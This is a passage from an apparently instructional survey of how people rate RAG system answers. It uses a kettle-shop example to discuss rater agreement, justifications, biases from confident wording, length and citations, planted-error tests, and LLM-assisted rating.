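Later studies of paired judgements have reported moderate to high agreement. SciArena used published researchers with an hour's training. A second expert in a similar field agreed with the first in 82% of 400 cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, and experts who judged a pair again at least two weeks later repeated their own verdict 94% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and it was higher for law (0.503)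 than for the arts (0.348).

Raters scoring single RAG answers have sometimes agreed as closely as raters comparing answers side by side. In *The Coverage Illusion*, the alphas for answer relevance and retrieval quality were higher than the pairwise average in the crowdsourcing study, even though no raters were removed. Rehman and colleagues' two raters also agreed on nearly every label. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, two people's faithfulness scores for 50 answers had a correlation of 0.96, although a correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness. The near-perfect agreement on WikiEval did come from pairwise comparisons, but one item in each pair was deliberately flawed.

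None of these studies had people judge the same RAG answers by both methods. Differences in the raters' training and expertise, and in the difficulty of the answers, could easily account for the range. The claim that comparing pairs is more reliable is plausible for qualities such as clarity and coverage, where raters have no natural zero point, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for the faithfulness of RAG answers.

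Rating responses individually and comparing them side by side can give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same responses. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where both responses got the same rating but raters still preferred one. The researchers noticed that people sometimes gave a denser response the higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

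Wang and colleagues found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores. But their raters scored both responses just before choosing between them, so they would naturally have tried to be consistent. Even so, when two responses had the same score, raters collectively preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the comparison picked up differences that the five-point scale missed.

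The choice of method can change which system ranks higher. Bansal and colleagues built one system that selected its responses using data from paired choices and another that used ratings. When people judged by choosing between responses, the first system improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, which put the second system slightly ahead. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found a similar disagreement with language models as judges. The order of 12 RAG configurations in paired comparisons had a correlation of −0.36 with their order by Ragas scores. With so few configurations, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship, but using one ranking to predict the other would have been no better than guessing.

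## Written justifications and marked evidence

If a rater gives kettle answer C a 3 for faithfulness, the developer can't tell from the number which part of the answer was at fault, or whether the rater looked at the passages. Some rating forms therefore ask for a reason as well as a score. The request can take three forms:

- free text, in which raters explain the score in their own words
- marked evidence, in which they copy or highlight the words that support the score
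- a choice from a list of reasons, such as "contradiction" or "adds new information"

Asking for a quotation makes raters look through the passages and lets someone else check the verdict quickly. A list gives labels that a team can count immediately. Free text is most useful for problems the scale doesn't cover. In Wang and colleagues' data, for example, some raters wrote that two responses were equally good, although the form had made them choose one. Raters in Fadnis and colleagues' study disliked that a Llama model often opened with "Sure I'd be happy to help", which a developer could hardly guess from a low score.

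### Justifying a score for answer C

Answer C reads: "Two years, including the heating element. Return postage is free." On the anchored scale for the kettle shop, it gets a 3 if missing exceptions are left to the question about completeness. A weak justification for that score would be:

- "Mostly accurate and helpful, but I'm not sure about the postage."

This rater may have searched the passages for postage and found nothing, or may simply doubt that a shop would pay for it. "Accurate" could refer to the passages or to the facts, and "helpful" belongs to a different question. A more useful justification would be:

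- "P1 covers all parts for two years, so the first sentence is supported. None of the three passages mentions postage, so the second is unsupported, though it may be true. I left the limescale exclusion in P2 to the completeness question."

This rater clearly judged whether the passages supported the answer rather than whether it was true. An auditor can check each statement against the passages and see how the rater handled P2.

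A justification can be just as useful when it exposes a mistake. Suppose another rater gives C a 5 and writes, "The shop does pay for return postage." The team can see from this comment that the rater judged whether C was true instead of whether the passages supported it, so they can correct the score and explain the rule again. Without the comment, they might think the rater was lenient. Raters are more likely to give such detail if the form asks which words are unsupported and which passages they checked, instead of just "Explain your score".

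### Does asking for evidence improve the rating?

The most direct test comes from search engine research. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to search topics. In one version, raters only chose a grade, while in the other they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five people judged each page in each version, and the researchers compared their grades with those of NIST's raters.

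The researchers ignored the excerpts when making this comparison, so any improvement had to come from asking for them. The table combines their figures with later ones from Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*:

| | Grade only | Grade and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One rater matches NIST, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| One rater matches NIST, three grades | 47% | 64% |
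| Majority of five matches NIST, relevant or not | 84% | 92% |
| Majority of five matches NIST, three grades | 74% | 84% |
| Fleiss' kappa between raters, relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced raters | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The combined ratings of three people who supplied excerpts were better than those of five who didn't. Supplying an excerpt added little time only for people who had completed at least 20 tasks, about 8% of participants. Newcomers took much longer, and their times fell more slowly when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking phrases in film reviews doubled the time needed, though those raters had to mark several phrases per review.

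The published figures are not quite consistent. A rough calculation, based on how closely the raters agreed and how often their majority was right, shows that the average rater must have matched NIST at least 71% of the time without excerpts and at least 85% with them. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but results were better on every measure when raters were asked for excerpts.

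Some of the improvement may also come from differences in who took part. Both versions paid five cents, so people who wanted quick money could have avoided the one that required an excerpt. Kutlu and colleagues checked whether experience explained the difference, using the 43% of the data they still had. Accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced raters and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the others, so experience is an unlikely explanation, but it is harder to rule out that more careful raters chose the version with the excerpt.

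In RAG evaluation, these results apply most directly to context relevance. A hurried rater can skip much of a web page but little of a 30-word passage, so the benefit may be smaller for short passages. It could be larger for faithfulness, where a rater may have to search several hundred words for support.

### Free-text reasons and clause-by-clause verdicts

The evidence for free-text justifications is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Drapeau and colleagues in which raters justified their answers, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more raters worked better. In a 2017 study of image labelling by Chang and colleagues, asking for justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. Alonso found in 2009 that many people who had to write comments wrote unhelpful ones.

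Wang and colleagues published the largest collection of written reasons here, 24,698 of them, averaging about four sentences each. Every rater had to write one, so there is no comparison group to show whether writing reasons helped the raters. The researchers also trained models to pick the better of two responses. A model trained to write out the human reasons scored 88.1 on a standard test, and one trained only on the choices scored 90.0. This suggests that the reasons did not help a model much, but it doesn't test their effect on raters.

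Raters can also show where a fault lies, without explaining it, by judging an answer in small pieces. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers, most around 200 words long. Three people scored each summary as a whole, and three people marked each clause as faithful or not. The clause marks were turned into a score by taking the percentage marked faithful.

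On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the standard set of biomedical summaries. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order. Rashkin and colleagues had found little advantage in judging short news summaries sentence by sentence, so the benefit may depend on the length of the text.

Part of the fall in spread probably comes from the scoring rule. Two people who notice the same bad clause might give the whole summary 60 and 85, but they would produce the same score if it were calculated as the percentage of good clauses. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters.

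Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would happen if each rater judged a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the full scores. This is encouraging, but the correlation is higher partly because the full scores include the same judgements. For a RAG answer, judging half the clauses would be good enough to estimate a system's average but could easily miss a single invented promise.

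### Using evidence to settle disagreements

McDonnell and colleagues also tried a version in which four reviewers saw the first rater's grade and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the grade. The first rater was correct on 78% of the pages. After the reviews, the combined verdict was correct on 96%, and no correct verdict had become wrong. With only one reviewer, it was correct on 85%.

Reviewers agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.85, but their verdicts weren't independent because they had all seen the same grade and excerpt from the first rater. They did sometimes change the grade. One first rater had marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, while quoting text about dogs that needed homes, and the reviewer reversed the grade. Another reviewer lowered a grade because the rescue organisation was in Australia and the searcher was probably American.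 The written topic didn't mention location, so the reviewer's comment revealed a gap in the instructions.

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, used excerpts to investigate disagreements on a larger scale. They collected about 25,000 judgements on 4,991 pages and examined 200 pages on which the crowd's majority disagreed with NIST's rater. The researchers sided with the crowd on 97 of them, so counting every such disagreement as a crowd error would have been wrong nearly half the time.

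The excerpts also helped separate different kinds of disagreement. For a question about how to identify a Norway spruce, one rater quoted a description of the tree's size and shoots but marked the page "probably not relevant". Three others quoted the same sentences and called the page relevant. All four had found the evidence but disagreed about how much was enough, so telling them to read more carefully wouldn't have helped. Another rater, who had to find quotes from Sun Tzu, pasted in a suitable one but chose "definitely not relevant", which looks like a slip or a misunderstanding of the scale.

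In these 200 difficult cases, about 27% of the crowd judgements that the researchers agreed with seemed to be right by accident. In the whole collection, 11.5% of the judgements came with text from a different page. Software can catch this error by checking that the quoted words appear in the right document, but it can't check free-text justifications this way.

Agreement between raters' excerpts is a less dependable sign of quality. In the 2016 study, discarding judgements whose excerpts differed from the others raised the accuracy of the combined verdict from 92% to 96%. In the larger study, the same filter lowered it from about 80% to between 75% and 78%. Two careful raters may support the same verdict with different sentences, and the filter could discard one of their judgements.

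### When there is nothing to quote

A quotation can't show that support for a claim is missing. A rater can quote P1 to support the two-year warranty, but can't quote anything to show that no passage mentions postage. Raters on Mechanical Turk had the same difficulty with irrelevant pages. Some pasted in text about the page's main topic, and others wrote "N/A".

One solution is to ask for quotations only when the verdict is positive. Kutlu and colleagues decided against this because a negative verdict would take less work, which might tempt raters to choose it. A form that requires an explanation only for low scores can create the opposite problem, since a 5 becomes the quickest answer.

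Kutlu and colleagues describe work by Hasanain and colleagues (2020) that asked raters to give excerpts from relevant pages and to choose a reason from a list for rejecting the others, or write their own if none fitted. For a RAG answer, the rater could highlight "Return postage is free", choose "no passage mentions this" and tick each passage after reading it. The ticks don't prove that the rater read the passages, but an auditor can search the few short passages to check that none mentions free return postage.

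### Turning reasons into counts

To count free-text reasons, a team first has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. It could start by reading a sample of comments and defining the faults that come up, such as "invented claim", "ignored exception" and "rater judged truth". One comment may need several codes. Two people then code the same comments separately, and the team calculates an agreement coefficient before they discuss their differences. A coefficient calculated after the discussion would mostly reflect the fact that they had settled those differences.

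For *Crowd vs. Expert*, two researchers judged the 200 pages without seeing the earlier verdicts, labelled how far they agreed with NIST, and met to settle their differences. They then went through the material twice to work out a reason for each disagreement. The whole process took about 30 hours.

Searching comments for keywords is much faster. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor to the data from Wang and colleagues, links a comment to correctness if it contains a word such as "accurate". By this method, 49.4% of comments concerned correctness and 31.2% concerned length. But "both answers are accurate" would count, even though accuracy can't explain a preference between them, and a comment that C "made up the postage" might be missed.

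Longer comments also contain more keywords. The newer project limited raters to one or two sentences, and the average comment length fell from 483 characters to 215. Every quality appeared in a smaller share of comments than before, but this doesn't mean that raters cared less about all of them.

A fixed list of reasons avoids the coding, but raters still have to interpret it. In the data from Cruz Blandón and colleagues, raters classed 27.4% of Hindi sentences as supported for an "other" reason, compared with 0.4% of French ones. They chose "wrong reasoning" for 10% of English sentences and less than 2% in every other language. The researchers attribute these differences to the questions and the models. But each language had its own raters, and agreement on specific reasons was low, so some of the differences may come from how raters used the list.

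### Thin reasons and persuasive ones

A rater's written reason may not be what led to the score. About 85% of the comments that Wang and colleagues collected opened with the verdict. A reader can't tell whether these raters decided first and looked for reasons afterwards, or reasoned first and then put their conclusion at the top, as people often do. Asking for evidence before the score might help, since the rater would at least have to look at the passages before committing to a number.

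It is also hard to judge a reason by its length. "Unsupported postage claim" explains C's score well, while "good answer, well grounded" could describe almost any answer. A minimum length would penalise the first rater and encourage the second to pad.

A well-written justification can make a rater seem more reliable than they are. A clumsy note that no passage mentions postage is more useful than a polished paragraph about C's "clear and well-supported guidance", which may have come from a language model. Auditors should therefore check the quoted evidence before reading the explanation, preferably without knowing who wrote it.

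## What sways raters besides the quality they are asked about

Suppose the kettle shop's system tells a customer, "Your kettle has full cover for five years, heating element included." P1 gives two years. If the sentence sounds so confident that none of five raters checks it, all five will mark it faithful. An agreement coefficient compares raters only with each other, so it stays high when they all make the same mistake.

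In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained people guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text. Some took its spelling, formality or clarity as signs of a human writer, and others took the same features as signs of a machine. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was about zero, so the problem was easy to see. A bias that pushes all raters in the same direction is harder to notice, and adding raters doesn't average it out. Finding it takes either a more careful check of the same answers or an experiment that changes only one feature of an answer.

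### A fault on one axis can lower the others

The halo effect is the tendency for a judgement of one quality to influence judgements of others. A rater who dislikes kettle answer B for mentioning 1962 may also mark it unfaithful, although P3 supports the sentence. Scores for the different qualities then rise and fall together, so the developer can't tell which part of the system to fix.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested whether raters judge different kinds of error separately by including answers that a model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than any other to state a false fact or contradict itself. Raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although their instructions told them to judge each error separately and gave the example of an answer that is correct but irrelevant.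 Such instructions are therefore not enough. The Dresden rater in Mangold and Hoffmann's study made a similar mistake, giving low marks for "topical correctness" because of factual errors.

Breaking the judgement into small pieces is a more promising remedy, though the best evidence comes from LLM judges. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) divided news summaries into two groups: those whose faithfulness to the article was about as good as their other qualities, and those whose faithfulness was much better or worse. A judge that keeps the qualities apart should match human scores about equally well in both groups. With a general-purpose prompt, the correlation with human scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. With a method that checks each small claim against the article, the difference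 was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

This should carry over to people, because a rater's opinion of style can have little effect on a judgment of whether "two years" appears in P1. But Li and Chaturvedi measured their judges against human scores, which may contain a halo effect too. The modest correlations between verdicts in Gienapp and colleagues' study also suggest that people can separate some qualities without such help.

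### Confident wording hides errors

People tend to assume that someone who sounds certain knows the subject. To measure the effect on ratings, the researchers behind *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had 2023 models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in five styles. Raters couldn't see the style instructions. They marked factual errors, which they could check on the web, and places where an answer misrepresented the request, including any article supplied with it. The second kind of error is close to unfaithfulness. The researchers then checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals:

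| Style | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, raters | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the answers became more confident, raters reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. Raters flagged factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in authoritative ones. They flagged so few authoritative answers that their raw agreement with one another would have looked excellent.

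The researchers' figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers knew what they were testing and the 24.6% may represent 14 errors in only 57 answers. But even the low end of its 95% interval, about 15%, is far above 2.2%.

Raters also missed repetition in authoritative answers. They reported it in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so raters may read authoritative text less closely. Complex language had a much weaker effect. Raters reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found somewhat more in the simple ones.

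Showing a system's uncertainty, by contrast, can lower trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on 4,927 people in the United States. Trust fell when colour marked the parts of an answer the system was unsure about, and fell by less when colour also marked the parts it was confident about.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests using trained, well-motivated raters or carefully combining the verdicts of several raters. Training is more likely to help, since combining verdicts mostly removes errors that raters don't share. Adding a warning to the instructions is easier. Thakur and colleagues told their LLM judge that fluent answers may contain slight inaccuracies, but they did not test whether the warning had any effect. For faithfulness, a team could also give raters a plain list of the answer's claims, which removes most of the tone.

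### Length and formatting

A long answer looks thorough, and an error in it takes up a smaller share of the text. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions. Some versions were correct, and others contained factual errors or language mistakes. Each type came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Raters compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings:

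| Version | 377 crowd workers | 20 "expert" raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. By the Elo formula, the long answer would win about 58% of such comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. The errors were obvious, for example an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

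The experts would have chosen the short, correct answer about 69% of the time. But they also favored length, rating long answers with one minor error (1137) above short, correct ones. Their ratings are rough because they made only 200 comparisons.

Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved GPT-4's ratings but not the crowd workers'. When asked a single question, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096). On accuracy alone, it rated them well below (993 to 1158). The crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 to 963).

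Separate questions can reduce spillover, but only if raters do the checking each question requires. These crowd workers had no source text. A rater judging faithfulness has the passages on screen, so a separate question is more likely to reduce spillover there.

Some of the preference for length is reasonable. Kettle answer A is longer than "Two years" because it deals with the heating element and the limescale exclusion. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added features of answers to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each was related to an answer's chance of winning a vote on the site of that name. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. On their normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in length would raise an even chance of winning to 58% overall and 54% for factual questions. This suggests that voters partly took account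 of how much detail a question needed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* similarly reports that overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

A preference for longer answers is always a bias when raters judge faithfulness, but when they judge answer relevance, it depends on what the extra words add. Analysts can adjust win rates for length, but this also removes credit that a longer answer has earned, such as A's for mentioning limescale.

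There is less evidence on whether formatting sways raters. On requests to edit or process text, visitors to a related site leaned towards a model without web search over the same model with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Miroyan and colleagues suspect that the lists and headings used by the model without search may have helped. SciArena standardises the format of answers, which prevents formatting from swaying raters.

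### Citations that reassure without supporting

A citation tells the reader that a claim can be checked, and a busy rater may treat that as proof that it is right. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured how far an answer's apparent quality can differ from the quality of its citations. In early 2023, they put 1,450 questions to four services that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. The questions included past Google searches, new posts on Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The raters were 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and they worked in three steps:

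1. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer was fluent, and that it was helpful and informative. Liu and colleagues call the second rating perceived utility.
2. They decided whether each sentence's citations together fully supported it. The share of sentences that passed is citation recall.
3. They decided whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. Citation precision is the share of citations that did their job.

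A citation that only partly supported a sentence counted towards precision if the sentence's citations fully supported it together but none did so alone. Answer A's sentence about limescale would therefore get credit for citing both P1 and P2. Most answers had one rater, but three people rated a sample of 250. Any two of them gave the same label more than 82% of the time on every judgement.

Fluency averaged 4.48 and perceived utility 4.50. Yet citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and only 74.5% of citations were accurate:

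| Service | Fluency | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Perceived utility and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, so the services that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. However, this correlation comes from the averages of only four services, and perceived utility varied by less than 0.3 points. It doesn't show that raters comparing two answers from the same service would prefer the one with worse citations. Perceived utility rose with citation recall among the three services other than YouChat, so there was no consistent pattern across all four.

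Liu and colleagues think copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution, which raters could rightly find unhelpful. The correlation therefore suggests that usefulness and support are different qualities more than it suggests that bad citations make an answer attractive.

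More worryingly, YouChat's answers averaged 4.62 for helpfulness although citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. The agree–disagree wording may have raised all the scores a little, but a team that collected only helpfulness ratings would have seen no sign of the poor citation support.

Later systems still had trouble with citations. In the TREC 2024 data from Thakur and colleagues, raters working without machine labels compared 6,742 sentences with the passages they cited. They found full support in 41% of cases and no support in 35%. These were research systems, so the figures don't show whether commercial services have improved.

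Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209) in more than 12,000 votes on 13 models from spring 2025. For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

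The type of source mattered less. Coefficients were slightly positive for technology sites (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and slightly negative for Wikipedia (−0.071). Voters may have had good reason to mark down Wikipedia, since its articles are often broad and may be out of date for news. In one example, an answer to a sports question that cited Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

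These results don't show that the citations caused the votes. Answers with more citations may also contain more information, and if the language model mislabelled some supporting pages as irrelevant, the two coefficients would be more similar than they should be.

Experiments give firmer evidence of what sways raters. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The experiment randomly showed them no citations, one or five, with links that were either relevant or taken from someone else's question. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and irrelevant links raised it less than relevant ones.

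Li and Aral also found that links raised trust, but whether the links were valid or invented made no difference in their experiment. The two studies' results may differ because a link taken from someone else's question often looks out of place, while an invented one can look right. The effect also varied by topic and was significant for only three of the nine search topics Li and Aral tested. Both studies measured trust, which isn't the same as a faithfulness rating from someone instructed to check.

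Citations seem to sway raters less when raters check them. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 9.8% of answers with citations. When they did this with random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Those who checked may already have been suspicious, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. Still, a faithfulness form should require raters to open the cited passage and quote from it. For answer relevance, hiding the citations is simpler, as Miroyan and colleagues did when they compared a model with and without web search on a general chatbot site.

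### Knowing too much or too little

Raters can judge faithfulness by what they already know instead of by the retrieved passage. Suppose a retrieved page wrongly says that the kettle switches off at 80°C, and the answer repeats it. A rater who knows that water boils at 100°C may mark the answer unfaithful, although it follows the page. This makes a faithful system look worse. The rater who gave answer C a 5 because the shop does pay for postage made the opposite mistake, counting a claim as faithful because it was true, although the passage didn't support it.

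There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. For *Savaal* (2025), experts answered machine-written quiz questions, saw the supposed answers, and then rated the questions. They rated the 109 questions they had got wrong lower for clarity, usability and the quality of the answer choices than the 1,411 they had got right. Their ratings of how well a question tested deep understanding hardly differed between the two groups. Some experts may have blamed the question for their own mistake, but unclear questions are also easier to get wrong.

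A rater who knows too little about a subject may mistake matching words for support. One of the answers that Liu and colleagues collected said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited said that Webb had confirmed its first such planet. A rater has to notice that confirming a planet isn't the same as photographing it, and that Webb's first isn't necessarily the first ever. Someone who knows little astronomy could easily miss these differences and mark the sentence as supported.

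Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology. This fits the idea that people rely on citations when they can't judge the content, but it doesn't show whether they do so in particular specialist subjects. Wu and Aji's study doesn't show this either, because its experts were people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

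Careful checking is also expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a protocol for marking errors that produced high agreement but took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. A team with less money could reserve specialists for sentences that depend on technical terms. The specialists would still need reminding to rely on the passage rather than their own knowledge, since they are the raters most likely to know when the passage is wrong.

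### Position, order and fatigue

In a side-by-side comparison, raters may favour the answer they see first or the one they read last. The evidence that people do this is inconsistent. Wu and Aji describe their crowd workers as almost unbiased about order in the introduction, but report a notable preference for the first answer in the analysis. Their experts leaned towards the second. Raters saw every pair in both orders, so a constant preference for one side would largely cancel out of the crowd's Elo ratings. Gienapp and colleagues compared the two orders and found no clear effect, though they could have missed a moderate one.

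The order of the questions also affects overall scores. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some raters looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and others gave only the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error. A team should therefore ask about invented claims first if it wants overall scores to reflect them. To capture a customer's natural reaction, it should ask for the overall score first or have different people give it.

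Fatigue is harder to study. Steady agreement throughout a questionnaire, as in Gienapp and colleagues' study, doesn't rule it out, because tired raters who all begin to skim could still agree. A better test is whether raters catch fewer known errors towards the end of a session. Shuffling the answers separately for each rater stops fatigue from always affecting the same answers.

### Measuring a bias with planted errors

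For that, the designer has to know where the errors are. The kettle shop could test whether confident wording hides unfaithful claims as follows:

1. Take 50 answers that careful raters have confirmed as faithful.
2. Copy each one and change a single claim, such as "two years" to "three years".
3. Rewrite both copies in a more confident style without adding or removing any claims.
4. Have someone who isn't rating the answers check that the claims still match.
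5. Mix the four versions into ordinary work, and show each rater only one version of each answer.

Suppose one rater judges each version, with these results:

| | Plain style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, and the rater flags the answer | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| No error, but the rater flags the answer | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Raters caught 80% of the planted errors in plain answers and 60% in confident ones. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, so the team would need a larger test to measure it well. The second row gives false alarms, which matter because a rater who flagged everything would catch every planted error. False alarms also fell for confident answers, so raters may have been more lenient about those answers in general.

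A bias this large could easily distort a comparison. Suppose two systems each make an unfaithful claim in 10% of their answers, but one writes plainly and the other confidently. At the rates in the table, raters would flag 17% of the plain system's answers and just under 10% of the confident system's.

Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes left out errors they had asked it to include, so they checked every answer and corrected it where necessary. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a model wrote the answer in each style from scratch, which probably changed the number of real errors as well as the tone. Rewriting a finished answer in each style avoids most of that problem.

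Researchers can test the effect of style alone without adding errors to the answers. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), LLM judges saw the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and had to choose the more faithful. The words were identical, so a consistent preference could not reflect a difference in faithfulness. However, the order was fixed, so a preference for one position could look like a preference for bullet points. A repeat with human raters should randomise the order and allow ties.

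*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a larger design for human raters. For each of four features (length, structure, jargon and flattery), 300 people compared pairs of answers from a sample of 100, and could declare a tie. Raters could compare answers for faithfulness in the same way if the two versions made the same claims.

Answer relevance is harder to test this way, because a longer or better organised version may serve the customer better. The shop could add a sentence of padding to one copy and the limescale exclusion to another. Raters who reward only the second copy are following the definition, while those who reward both equally are responding to length.

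Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the share that raters catch is best treated as an upper limit on the share of natural errors they would catch. Including some real errors from an earlier audit would give a more realistic figure.

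## Raters who are shown, or who use, a language model's judgement

A language model can contribute to a set of "human" ratings in several ways. For the kettle shop, they would be:

- highlighting: a model marks the sentences in the passages most likely to support the answer, and the rater chooses the label
- post-editing: a model proposes a label, such as "full support", and the rater keeps or changes it
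- checking a sample: an LLM judge labels every answer by itself, and raters label some of them to find out how far to trust it
- covert use: the shop asks for a human judgement, but the rater pastes the answer into a chatbot and copies the verdict

### Highlighted evidence

In the study by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, raters saw highlights chosen by Meta's Llama 3 70B. The researchers added them because Krishna and colleagues had found that highlights help raters do the task and agree with each other. But nobody rated the answers without highlights, so it isn't clear how much the highlights contributed to the high agreement.

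Highlights can also lead raters to overlook relevant text. A model asked to find support for "Two years, including the heating element" would mark P1 but probably not P2, because the limescale exclusion doesn't support the claim, so hurried raters could miss it. This study carried a further risk because Llama 3 70B had also written a fifth of the answers. A model that misreads a passage when writing an answer may well highlight the same passage as evidence for it.

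Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what kind of help to show raters. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true. This is a test of correctness rather than faithfulness, but it involves similar checking of claims against evidence. An assistant model searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the model had the lowest confidence.

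Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. These raters did not see the assistant's verdict. When it was right, they were more accurate than unassisted raters (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong, they were no less accurate (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unassisted raters.

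Quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing raters everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, made them less accurate. Highlights without a verdict are therefore a reasonable aid for new raters, but a team should check periodically that they still help.

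### Post-editing in the TREC 2024 support study

For TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared NIST's raters with GPT-4o on the answers 45 systems gave to 36 questions. The raters made 10,907 judgements of whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. On 22 questions (6,742 judgements), they didn't see GPT-4o's label. On the other 14 (4,165 judgements), they saw the label but no explanation for it.

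| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Labels one level apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Labels two levels apart | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o chose the higher label | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o chose the lower label | 13.2% | 7.8% |

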